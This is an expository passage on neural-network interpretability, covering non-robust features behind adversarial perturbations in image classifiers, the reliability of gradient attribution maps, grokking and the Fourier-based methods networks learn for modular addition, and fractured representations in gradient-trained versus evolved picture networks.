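Image classifiers rely on some patterns that people cannot see even when they compare two versions of a photograph side by side, unlike a metal token on an X-ray, which is easy to see once someone points to it. The evidence for these patterns comes from adversarial perturbations, which are tiny changes to an input designed to make a model give a wrong output. Making one takes the same kind of calculation as training. Backpropagation computes how fast the loss changes with each pixel, and the attacker then changes the pixel values while keeping the weights fixed.

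### Training on photographs with wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, tested whether the patterns behind these perturbations predict the label in ordinary photographs. They used CIFAR-10, whose small photographs show ten classes of animals and vehicles, and followed these steps:

1. Train an ordinary network on the original photographs.
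2. Choose a target class for each training photograph.
3. Change the photograph's pixels in 100 small steps so that the network assigns it to the target class. The total change (the square root of the summed squares of all the pixel changes) must stay within 0.5, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1.
4. Replace the photograph's label with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the altered photographs only, and test it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

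Each photograph has 3,072 colour values, so a change of 0.5 spread evenly would move each value by about 0.009, or roughly two of 256 brightness levels. An altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, so its new label looks wrong.

In one version, the researchers chose each target at random, so what a person sees in the photograph had almost nothing to do with the label. In the other, they always chose the next class in the list, so they altered every photograph of a cat towards "deer" and labelled it "deer". A network that learned from the visible content of this second set would call every cat in the test set a deer and misclassify almost every other image too.

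| Training photographs | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, random target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10. The results for Restricted ImageNet, which has larger photographs in nine broad classes, are harder to judge because 118 of its 203 original categories are dogs. If the test photographs follow these proportions, a classifier that always answered "dog" would be right 58% of the time.

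As a control, Ilyas and colleagues built the same two CIFAR-10 sets with a network trained to resist perturbations. Each step of this adversarial training alters the photographs to raise the loss, then corrects the weights on the altered versions. Small changes seldom alter this network's answers, so they should add little that predicts the target class. New networks trained on these sets scored only 25.2% with random targets and 5.8% with the next class. The next-class network had learned the visible content instead. It scored 65.5% when the test labels were also shifted by one class, while the new network from the main experiment scored 16.2%.

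The new networks from the main experiment also classified photographs from CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of similar images, with 55% accuracy for random targets and 44% for the next class. The result therefore does not come from a peculiarity of the original test set.

### Why low error favours such patterns

In their definitions, $f(x)$ is a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the label $y$ is +1 or −1, and $\delta$ is any change within the attacker's limit. The feature is useful if

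$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho \quad\text{for some } \rho > 0$$

and it is robust if it stays useful after the worst allowed change to every example:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps predict the label on ordinary images, but small changes chosen to fool the classifier can remove or reverse its link with the label. The ordinary loss is averaged only over unaltered images, so nothing in it favors robust features over non-robust ones.

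Suppose that $x_1$ equals the label plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and $x_2$ equals a tenth of the label plus independent normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first input alone gives 84.1% accuracy. The second gives 97.7%, because its signal is a tenth as large but its noise is only a twentieth as large. The best weight for each input is proportional to its signal divided by its noise variance, which is 1 for $x_1$ and 0.1/0.0025 = 40 for $x_2$. With these weights, the two inputs together give 98.7%.

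Suppose an attacker can move each input by a distance of 0.2. For a positive case, the output averages 1 × 1 + 40 × 0.1 = 5, and the attack lowers it by 8, which is 0.2 times the length of the weight vector. Accuracy falls to 9%. A classifier that used only $x_1$ would still be right 79% of the time under the same attack. A person who cannot notice a difference of 0.2 would see the evidence in $x_1$ and miss the evidence in $x_2$. The input gradient is (1, 40), so a gradient map would be brightest at $x_2$, where this person sees nothing, and would correctly show which input affects the output most.

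### Useful patterns or faults in one network?

Several researchers published replies in *Distill* in August 2019. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the perturbations add faint traces of robust features, and found that these traces could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random-target version. They cannot explain the accuracy in the next-class version, where the visible content points to the wrong answer.

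Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without perturbing any images. He trained a network on CIFAR-10 for only two passes through the data, had it label all 50,000 training photographs, and kept the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained only on these photographs and their wrong labels classified 49.7% of the test photographs correctly. Wallace concluded that the wrong labels carry information about the network that produced them, so training on them partly copies that network. He also had a network trained on handwritten digits label photographs of clothes as digits. A new network trained on the clothes with those labels classified 91% of real digits correctly.

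Ilyas and colleagues answered that copying works only if the original network's features predict the label. For example, a weak network might call a horse on grass a frog because it associates green with frogs, and a new network that learned this association would often be right about frogs. This is a reasonable reading of Wallace's photographs, but it also means that a network can do well after training on wrong labels without using any invisible pattern. Wallace's result therefore shows that the new network's accuracy is not enough evidence of invisible patterns without controls.

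Nakkiran (2019) ran the most informative control in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. Perturbations made for one network usually fool others trained on the same task. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this to the networks having learned similar features. Nakkiran made perturbations that fooled only the network they were made for. At each step, he lowered that network's loss for the wrong class and ten other networks' loss for the true class. He then repeated the next-class experiment with these perturbations.

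| Perturbation | Fools its own network | Fools a newly trained network | New network's accuracy, true labels | New network's accuracy, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Both kinds of photograph got their labels from the same network's mistakes, but only the standard kind taught a new network anything about the true classes. This counts against copying as a full explanation. It also shows that some perturbations exploit faults in one network's weights. (Nakkiran allowed a total change of 2.5, five times the limit in the original CIFAR-10 experiment.)

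He also produced such faults in data without any fragile pattern. The images were all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of the labels were wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a simple linear rule could tolerate a change of 0.9 in every pixel. He trained a network on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of them, and a change of 0.01 could then alter its answer on almost every test image. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it fitted the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues accepted these examples and replied that they had never claimed all perturbations use predictive features.

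### Later tests of the finding

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates perturbations that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs", which exploit blind spots in one particular set of weights. Researchers still disagree about what the non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of these features respond to small, predictive parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, a person could learn to describe some of them, though perhaps not to notice a faint change in one.

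Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, tested whether the patterns are useful outside training with labels. They built one set of images with mainly robust features and another with mainly non-robust features. They trained networks on each set with labels and with three methods that need no labels, such as filling in hidden parts of an image. They then measured the accuracy of a linear classifier on top of each network, as a share of the accuracy the same method reached with the original photographs. On CIFAR-10, the lowest share across the four methods was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust features. On a larger set of photographs, the share for non-robust features was 0.645 when training used labels and 0.141 when the network learned to remove noise from images.

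Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are not really useful and call them shortcuts tied to one way of training. Their results limit the original claim that these patterns predict labels in new photographs, since a network that learns without labels mostly fails to pick them up. But the claim still holds for networks trained with labels.

Their second finding is a more serious challenge to the other main claim of the 2019 work, that ordinary training on the robust images gives a fairly robust network. Ilyas and colleagues had reported 21.85% accuracy under attack for such a network, against 0% for one trained on the original photographs. With a stronger attack of the same size, Li and colleagues measured at most 18.9%, far below the 70.9% that adversarial training achieved in the 2019 paper. Removing fragile patterns from the data is therefore not enough to make a network robust.

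### Why test error does not expose them

The hospital shortcut worked on new images from the training hospitals but failed in Indiana. The non-robust patterns worked on both the ordinary test set and CIFAR-10.1. As far as these tests show, the patterns belong to photographs of cats and deer in general, so a network that uses them can still classify new photographs correctly. They cause errors when someone deliberately alters them, so only an attack reveals how much a network depends on them.

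Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as models rely on non-robust features, nobody can expect an explanation to be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Their argument is strongest for patterns that resemble noise. If many non-robust features are whiskers and noses, as the 2021 paper proposes, an explanation could name them and still be faithful. In either case, an explanation that shows only large, familiar shapes would leave out part of what the network uses.

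### Adding the same amount to every logit

Gradient maps of ordinary networks often look noisy, as this argument would predict, but some clearly trace the object in the photograph. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the gradient of a logit can take any form without changing the classifier's decisions, which makes the clear maps puzzling.

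A classifier turns its logits $f_1, f_2, \dots$ into probabilities with the softmax formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{f_i}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

Adding the same quantity to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of each softmax probability by the same number, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, if one input $x$ gives two classes the logits $2x$ and $-x$, the probability of the first class is $1/(1+e^{-3x})$, which depends only on the difference between the logits, $3x$.

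| Added to both logits | Logits | Probability of class 1 at $x = 1$ | Gradient of the first logit | Gradient of $\log p_1$ at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $2x$, $-x$ | 0.953 | 2 | 0.142 |
| $5x$ | $7x$, $4x$ | 0.953 | 7 | 0.142 |
| $-2x$ | $0$, $-3x$ | 0.953 | 0 | 0.142 |

The three classifiers give the same probabilities for every $x$, but judging by the gradient of the first logit, the input matters a great deal in the second and not at all in the third. If $x$ were an image, the added quantity could be any function of the pixels, and the map could show any picture.

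Training does not determine which version a network ends up with. The cross-entropy errors (target minus probability) add up to zero across the classes, so the loss's corrections to a weight that raised all the logits equally would cancel exactly.

The repair is to differentiate the logarithm of the probability instead of the logit:

$$\nabla \log p_i = \nabla f_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla f_j$$

Anything added to every logit cancels because it appears once in the first term and once in the average. In the example, the result is $3(1-p_1)$ for all three versions.

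This removes the ambiguity but leaves other problems. The repaired gradient is still close to zero where the probability curve is flat, only 0.0004 at $x = 3$. Srinivas and Fleuret note that random noise from training can easily outweigh such small values. They also show that two models with nearly the same loss can have very different gradients. Adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ to the loss changes it by at most 0.001, but changes its gradient by up to 10.

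### What a readable map may show instead

Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a logit's gradient partly describes what images of the class look like. If we treat $e^{f_i(x)}$ as an unscaled probability density over images of class $i$, the logit's gradient points in the direction that makes the image more typical of the class. The softmax probabilities do not determine this density, but if it happens to resemble the true distribution of photographs, the gradient will follow shapes that occur in photographs.

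To test this, they trained four versions of a network on CIFAR-100. One was ordinary, one had a penalty that pushed its density towards that of real photographs, one had a penalty that pushed it away, and one had a penalty on large logit gradients. They then replaced the pixels that each map marked as least important with the image's average and measured the loss of accuracy. The maps that best identified unimportant pixels came from the network pushed towards real photographs and the one with the gradient penalty, and the worst came from the network pushed away from real photographs. Yet the network pushed away was more accurate than the one pushed towards them (74.87% against 72.20%), so the better maps did not come from higher accuracy.

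Srinivas and Fleuret also used all four sets of maps to choose pixels for the ordinary network. Maps from the second and fourth networks predicted the ordinary network's behaviour better than its own maps did. When a map works well for a network it did not come from, much of its success must come from the photographs. Srinivas and Fleuret do not know why ordinary training produces a realistic density, and they advise against explanations based on logit gradients.

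### Networks that resist unnatural changes

Gradient maps look clearest in networks trained to resist perturbations, an effect called perceptually aligned gradients. *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) attributes this to how these networks respond to changes that take an image outside the natural range of the data. Realistic photographs are a tiny fraction of all possible arrangements of pixels. Any small change to a photograph can be split into a part that leads to another realistic image and a part that leads away from realistic images.

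In the earlier example with two identical inputs, $x_1$ always equals $x_2$, so realistic cases lie on a line, and any change that makes the inputs differ moves off it. For the weights (1, 0), the gradient is the sum of (½, ½), which runs along the line, and (½, −½), which points off it. So half of the gradient's squared length is off the line, and half of the output's response to small random noise comes from noise in that direction. For the weights (½, ½), both shares are zero. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the two shares are always equal when the noise is very small, so a network whose output doesn't respond to unrealistic changes has gradients that look like realistic changes.

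Methods for making networks robust discourage sensitivity to every kind of change in an image, realistic or not. But the network still has to tell real photographs apart, so it keeps the sensitivity it needs for that and loses more of the rest. Across several such methods, Srinivas and colleagues found that the networks responded less to unrealistic changes than to realistic ones, and that this was associated with gradients resembling those of an image generator. They also found that networks can be made too robust, and that the level of robustness affects both accuracy and how natural the gradients look.

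They also claim that the best possible classifier has gradients only on the parts of an image that carry information about the class, such as the bird and not the background. They define background as any part whose contents are independent of the label. The suppressor in the two-input Gaussian classifier meets that definition, but the best classifier still gives it a weight of −0.53. The claim also requires that the background does not help to interpret the rest of the image.

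A clear gradient can be a faithful description of a robust network, but that network is a different classifier. Ilyas and colleagues proved, for normally distributed data and a slightly simplified attack, that robust training acts as if each input had more noise than it really has. A variance $\sigma^2$ becomes

$$\tfrac12\sigma^2 + \tfrac1\lambda + \sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \tfrac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

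where $\lambda$ is smaller for stronger attacks. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights in the earlier example change from (1, 40) to about (0.84, 0.85). The visible input now has as much influence as the invisible one, and accuracy drops from 98.7% to 86% without an attack. Real networks pay a similar price. Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, compared an ordinary photograph classifier with 75.59% accuracy and a robust version with 56.25%. The gradient maps of the robust version showed the outline of a goblet where those of the ordinary one showed noise.

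Smoothing can make the ordinary network's map look clear too. Bansal and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to the ordinary network, and its maps became up to 1.4 times more similar to the robust network's plain gradient maps as the number of noisy copies averaged increased. Guided Backprop, which lets only positive signals through the backward pass, raised the similarity from 0.239 to 0.377 on a scale where identical pictures score 1. Neither method changes the network or what it relies on, so a clear-looking map is not evidence of a faithful one. Testing whether a map is faithful requires editing the image, as with the marker swaps on X-rays.

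## A network that memorises sums and later computes them

Researchers have trained small networks on arithmetic and worked out from the weights how the trained networks get their answers. They chose arithmetic because it has exact rules, so a network's method can be compared with a correct one. That comparison is hard for an image classifier, because nobody can write down the exact rule that separates photographs of cats from photographs of deer.

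### Adding on a clock face

The usual task is modular addition, which is like adding hours on a clock. On a 12-hour dial, 9 + 5 is 2, because the count starts again after 12, which is called the modulus. One way to get the answer is to add angles. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. They add up to 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, the position of 2.

A network can do the same with multiplication and addition if it describes each position by a cosine (the height above the centre of the dial) and a sine (the distance to the right). Two identities from school trigonometry give the position of the sum:

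$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 9, the cosine and sine are 0 and −1. For 5, they are −0.866 and 0.5. The first identity gives 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5, and the second gives (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866. These are the cosine and sine of 60°.

### A long delay before unseen sums

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. The network received the numbers, each from 0 to 112, as arbitrary symbols, with no indication that 5 comes after 4, and output a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. The researchers trained it on about 3,830 (30%) of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums and tested it on the rest.

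The network had memorised the training sums after about 1,400 passes through them, but it kept failing on unseen sums, and its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes. Alethea Power and colleagues first reported this delay, known as grokking, in 2022. The delay can be much longer. In *Are UFOs Real?* (Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues, 2026), a transformer trained on division modulo 97 fitted its training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve 99% of the unseen ones.

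### The method inside the trained network

Nanda and colleagues found that the trained network uses a version of the clock method. The first layer turns each number into 128 values, called the number's embedding. After training, these values are almost entirely sines and cosines of the number at a few frequencies. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k$ is $k/113$ of a full turn. At frequency 14, each step of 1 covers about 45°. Eight steps make almost a full turn, so numbers that are 8 apart sit next to each other on that circle.

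The middle layers combine the two numbers. A transformer's attention heads compute an attention weight for each input position and multiply the values there by it. Because these attention weights depend on the two numbers, the result contains products of their sines and cosines, as the identities require. The 512 hidden units that follow help compute the cosine and sine of $w_k(a+b)$.

The last layer then scores every candidate answer $c$ by

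$$\sum_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

with a weight for each frequency. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer, so the right answer has the largest sum. One frequency would be enough in principle, but the margin would be tiny. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the cosines for the right answer and two wrong ones, with all five frequencies weighted equally.

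| Candidate answer | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Wrong by 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| Wrong by 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

Frequency 14 hardly distinguishes the three candidates. Frequency 35 rules out the answer that is wrong by 8, and frequency 52 counts against both wrong answers.

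At school, people learn to add the numbers and subtract 113 if the total is 113 or more. The network never computes the ordinary total. Its method is still exact, and anyone who knows some trigonometry can follow it. Its features are therefore interpretable, though few people would have thought to look for "the cosine of the number at frequency 14".

### Removing the key frequencies

Nanda and colleagues tested whether their description of the network was correct by changing the network. For 433 of the 512 hidden units, a formula built from sines and cosines of a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in the unit's output. The researchers replaced each of these units with its formula. They also found ten directions in the hidden units' combined output, a cosine and a sine for each key frequency, and tried keeping only those directions or removing only those.

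| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| 433 hidden units replaced by formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Only the ten key directions kept | 0.00000012 |
| Only the key frequencies kept in the logits | 0.00000007 |
| The ten key directions removed | 5.27 |

Giving all 113 answers the same probability would give a loss of 4.73 (the natural logarithm of 113), so the network did worse than guessing without the ten directions. Keeping only the key frequencies improved its performance, which suggests that everything else it computes is slight noise. The explanation therefore accurately describes how the network computes its answers.

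The researchers repeated the training from four other random starting points. Each network used the same method with three or four key frequencies, but the frequencies differed from run to run. A hidden unit that tracks frequency 14 in one network may have no counterpart in another that adds equally well.

### Two solutions with almost no training loss

After 1,400 passes, the network worked largely as a lookup table for the training sums, but by the end of training it used a general method to compute sums. The training loss was almost zero in both cases, so the loss alone cannot explain why training moved the network from one to the other.

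Nanda and colleagues followed the change by removing the key frequencies from the logits at many points during training and measuring the loss on the training sums. At first this raised the loss only a little, because the network had stored the answers in other ways. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it raised the loss more and more as the network gradually replaced stored answers with computed ones, although the ordinary training and test losses hardly changed. The network suddenly improved on unseen sums between passes 9,400 and 14,000, when the remaining stored answers disappeared and stopped interfering with the computed ones.

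Weight decay seems to drive this change. Once the network gets the training sums right, the error signal is close to zero, so the loss hardly moves the weights. Weight decay keeps shrinking them, which favours whichever solution gives the same answers with smaller weights. A lookup table needs more weight for every sum it stores, while the clock method needs the same amount for any number of sums. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the table needs 1 unit of squared weight per sum and the clock method needs 3,000 in all. With 3,830 training sums, the table would need more squared weight than the clock method, but with 2,550 it would need less.

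The experiments fit this pattern. With 10% or 20% of the sums, the network had not learned to generalise after 40,000 passes. With 30% to 50% it generalised after a delay, and with 60% or more it generalised immediately. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, credits Varma and colleagues with a theory of this kind, in which a memorising and a generalising part of the network compete under weight decay. Varma and colleagues then observed two new effects that the theory had predicted. In ungrokking, a network that has learned the general method goes back to memorising when training continues on too few examples. In semi-grokking, the delayed improvement stops short of full accuracy.

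In the experiments by Nanda and colleagues, networks trained without weight decay or another form of regularisation never generalised. Dropout, which randomly switches off hidden units during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. Sheppard and colleagues, however, cite several cases of grokking without weight decay, including one in which the weights were growing. In their own experiments, they shortened the delay before generalisation with a different penalty that encourages regular patterns inside the network.

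### The pizza method

Gradient descent also finds methods other than the clock method for this task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with attention fixed to weight both numbers equally. Both learned to place the numbers on circles and solved the unseen sums. But the network with fixed attention could only add the two positions together before its hidden units, so it had no easy way to multiply them and used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza method.

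On the 12-hour dial, this method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For 9 + 5, that point is at 210°, half a radius from the centre. For 1 + 1 it is at 30° on the rim, and for 3 + 11 it is at 30°, half a radius out. All three sums equal 2 on the dial, and all three points lie on one line through the centre. Each answer has its own line, 15° from the next, so the dial divides into 24 slices, with two opposite slices for each answer. The network only has to find which pair of slices contains the point. Because opposite slices correspond to the same answer, it needs absolute values, which hidden units can compute easily.

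The two methods give different logits:

$$\text{clock: } \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

The extra factor is the distance of the halfway point from the centre. It is 0.5 for 9 + 5 and 0 for 1 + 7, because 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the dial. The halfway point for 2 + 8 is also the centre, so the method cannot distinguish 2 + 8 from 1 + 7, although the answers are 10 and 8. With a modulus of 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite get weak scores. The network uses several circles, and the pairs that are nearly opposite differ from circle to circle. It got every sum right with all six circles in its embedding, but only 32.8% when one was left.

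Zhong and colleagues used input gradients to tell the methods apart. If a network adds the two embeddings first, a small change to either has the same effect on the output, so the gradients for the two numbers must match. Their average similarity was 99% in the network with fixed attention and 33% in the ordinary one. The gradients were informative because the researchers had two exact methods in mind that predicted different results.

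Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the attention the network could adjust. Below a certain threshold, most circular networks used the pizza method, and above it they used the clock method. The threshold was higher in wider networks, which they explain by saying that extra width gives the ordinary layers more capacity but helps attention less. In a network eight times the usual width, they eventually found the pizza method even with attention fully adjustable.

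Many networks fitted neither description. Among the single-layer transformers that solved all the unseen sums, only 34% had embeddings that formed clean circles, and in deeper networks 6% to 12% did. The test for a clean circle was strict, so some of the others may have been only slightly distorted circles. But some embeddings formed lines or curves in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues left for later study how those networks computed the sums.

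### One algorithm or several?

Two later papers, which share several researchers, argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one method. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. A prime modulus such as 113 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but each frequency still narrows the answer down to a group of neighbours on its circle, and only the right answer is in every group. McCracken and colleagues showed that the number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, and they found the same trend in trained networks. They do not know why one exception, a network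 with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding, uses every available frequency.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. They grouped the first layer of hidden units by frequency and examined the total inputs to each group. A true clock would produce a circle, but both networks produced the same filled disc, as the pizza method does. They conclude that the clock does not arise naturally in practice.

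This is strong evidence that the two networks start the calculation in the same way, but their outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues had measured how little the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the two numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher means less dependence, the pizza network got 0.17 and the clock network got 0.85. The remaining disagreement is partly about how much two calculations must differ to count as separate algorithms. It does not affect the experiments in which Nanda and colleagues removed key frequencies, because those tested which frequencies the network uses for its final scores.

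### The effect of the learning rule

The same method can also be spread over different numbers of hidden units. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a network to add modulo 31 with backpropagation and a standard optimiser. Judging by the size of the weights leaving each unit, the calculation was concentrated in the equivalent of 154 of the first layer's 256 hidden units, and about 84 units were almost unused. They then rescaled the weight gradients during training so that every unit in that layer received the same amount of credit, without changing the direction of any unit's gradient. This spread the calculation over the equivalent of 254 units. The method and the training loss stayed about the same, but accuracy on unseen sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

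Their explanation again involves weight decay, which constantly pulls weights towards zero, so units that receive too little credit to withstand it fade. Ranking the hidden units by importance would give very different descriptions of the two networks, although both add in the same way. The spread-out network was more robust when the researchers deleted random units, while the concentrated one learned subtraction about twice as fast, largely by using its idle units.

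### Other networks and other operations

Frequencies of this kind appear in several types of network. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) found that five frequencies held 98.5% of the strength of a transformer's embedding for addition modulo 97, and about 75% in networks without attention. It calls such patterns universal, but the comparison used one training run per network type. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that received numbers as pictures. Sager and colleagues cite grokking in recursive feature machines, which learn without backpropagation.

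It is less clear why training finds these frequencies. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that training need not discover sines and cosines just because they can represent modular addition. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) compares the process to a lottery in which each hidden unit starts with a random mixture of frequencies, which compete during training until one dominates. However, Memana (2026) shows in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* that a network with a single hidden unit need not settle on one frequency. All of these networks are small and learn one narrow task, so the results do not establish how a large language model adds.

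*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer trained on multiplication modulo 113 had learned a readable method, which became visible when the numbers were put in a different order. Multiplication becomes addition when each number is written as a power of one fixed number. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so 2 × 6 is 3⁵, which is 5. When the researchers arranged the numbers by their exponents, the transformer's embedding had only a few frequencies, and its hidden units fell into clear groups. The network had been using a clock for the exponents. With the numbers in their usual order, the embedding seemed to use almost every frequency at once, which made the network look unreadable.

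## The same picture drawn by an evolved network and a gradient-trained one

Networks that draw pictures are easier to inspect than the multiplication network, because the pixels of a picture already have a natural arrangement. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two networks that draw the same skull. People bred one over many generations by choosing the pictures they liked, and gradient descent trained the other to copy the result. The two networks produce the skull with very different hidden units.

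### Hidden units as pictures

Each network draws only one picture. It takes a pixel's position and outputs that pixel's colour, so running it once for each pixel produces the whole picture. The inputs are the horizontal position $x$, the vertical position $y$, the distance from the centre and a constant. The outputs are hue, saturation and brightness.

A hidden unit also has one value for each pixel position, so the researchers could draw each unit as a picture that shows its value for every possible input. Nobody can do this for a language model, which has far too many possible inputs.

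The units apply several functions to their totals, including sine waves and a bell curve. The bell curve $2e^{-x^2}-1$ has the same value at $x$ and $-x$, so a unit that applies it to the horizontal position alone draws a left-right symmetrical picture. The vertical position and the distance from the centre are also equal at mirrored points, so any later unit that combines only these quantities is symmetrical too.

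### How people bred the skull

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred pictures. It showed a visitor 15 pictures, each drawn by its own small network, and the visitor picked one or more as parents. The software then used an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT to make the next generation by combining the parents' networks and randomly changing their weights. NEAT also occasionally added a unit or a connection, so the networks, which started small, grew over time. Visitors could publish a picture for others to continue breeding.

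The site set no target, so a visitor whose egg began to resemble a teapot could continue towards a teapot. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between iterations 20 and 36, long before they looked like a skull, and their descendants inherited the symmetry.

The evolved skull network had irregular wiring, with many connections that skipped layers. Kumar and colleagues rewrote it as an ordinary layered network without changing what it computes, adding units that pass a value on unchanged wherever a connection had skipped a layer. They then trained a second network, with the same layers and the same mix of functions, from random weights on all 65,536 pixels of the skull for 100,000 steps with a squared-error loss.

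### Symmetry at the start or only at the end

In the layered version of the evolved network, only 24 units produce distinct pictures, and the rest repeat earlier ones. Symmetry appears early and lasts through the later layers. Separate units correspond to the overall shape of the skull and to the eyes, nose and mouth.

In the gradient-trained copy, the units form a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns that look little like a skull. The patterns in its 12 underlying layers are not mirror-symmetric, and the symmetry appears only at the output.

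This is unsurprising given the update rule. Random starting weights connect $x$ to every unit in the first layer, so hardly any unit starts out symmetrical. The loss compares the output colours with the correct ones pixel by pixel, so it falls when either eye improves, whether or not the same weights draw both. Once both eyes are right, the error is close to zero, and no correction remains that could merge separate ways of drawing them into one.

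### Changing one weight at a time

Kumar and colleagues also used weight sweeps to compare the finished networks. They moved one weight up and down by visible amounts, kept the others fixed, and watched the picture change. A sweep shows which other pictures the network can draw when only that weight changes.

In the evolved skull network, one weight opens and closes the mouth and another makes the skull wink. The wink breaks the symmetry but leaves the rest of the face intact. In the gradient-trained copy, varying single weights distorts the skull in ways that match no part of a face. The same contrast appears with a butterfly and an apple. One weight in the evolved apple network swings the stem around the top of the apple. In the gradient-trained apple network, a weight that changes the size of the apple also changes the stem.

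The researchers judged these changes by eye. They printed the sweeps that showed each network at its best, while trying to keep the selection representative, and published the complete set for others to check.

### What "fractured" and "entangled" mean

Kumar and colleagues call a representation (the way a network encodes information internally) fractured if it splits the information behind one concept into disconnected pieces, so that different situations use different pieces when a single mechanism would have been enough. They call it entangled if behaviours that should be independent influence each other. For example, changing a person's hair colour in a generated image might also alter the foliage behind them. The opposite is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity and keeps independent behaviours separate. Their fractured entangled representation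 hypothesis is that training a network towards a fixed objective, typically with gradient descent, tends to produce representations that are both fractured and entangled.

The function $|x|$, which is symmetrical about zero, gives a small example. Here are three ways to compute it:

| Formula | Starting weights | Weights after retraining on the right half | New slope, right | New slope, left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
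| $k\lvert x\rvert$ | $k=1$ | $k=0.5$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a\max(0,x)+b\max(0,-x)$ | $a=b=1$ | $a=0.5$, $b=1$ | 0.5 | 1 |
| $c\max(0,x)+d\,x$ | $c=2$, $d=-1$ | $c=1.75$, $d=-1.25$ | 0.5 | 1.25 |

All three formulas start with the same output for every $x$, so any loss computed from the output is the same for all three. The last three columns show the result of then training each one by gradient descent on positive values of $x$ only, with a target slope of 0.5. In the formula with $k$, one weight controls both sides, so the function stays symmetrical. The formula with $a$ and $b$ is fractured because each side has its own weight, and training changes only one of them. The formula with $c$ and $d$ is entangled because $d$ affects both sides. When $x$ is positive, both weights receive the same input and therefore equal corrections, but changing $d$ also makes the left side steeper as the right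 becomes shallower.

### Could the copy have a hidden order?

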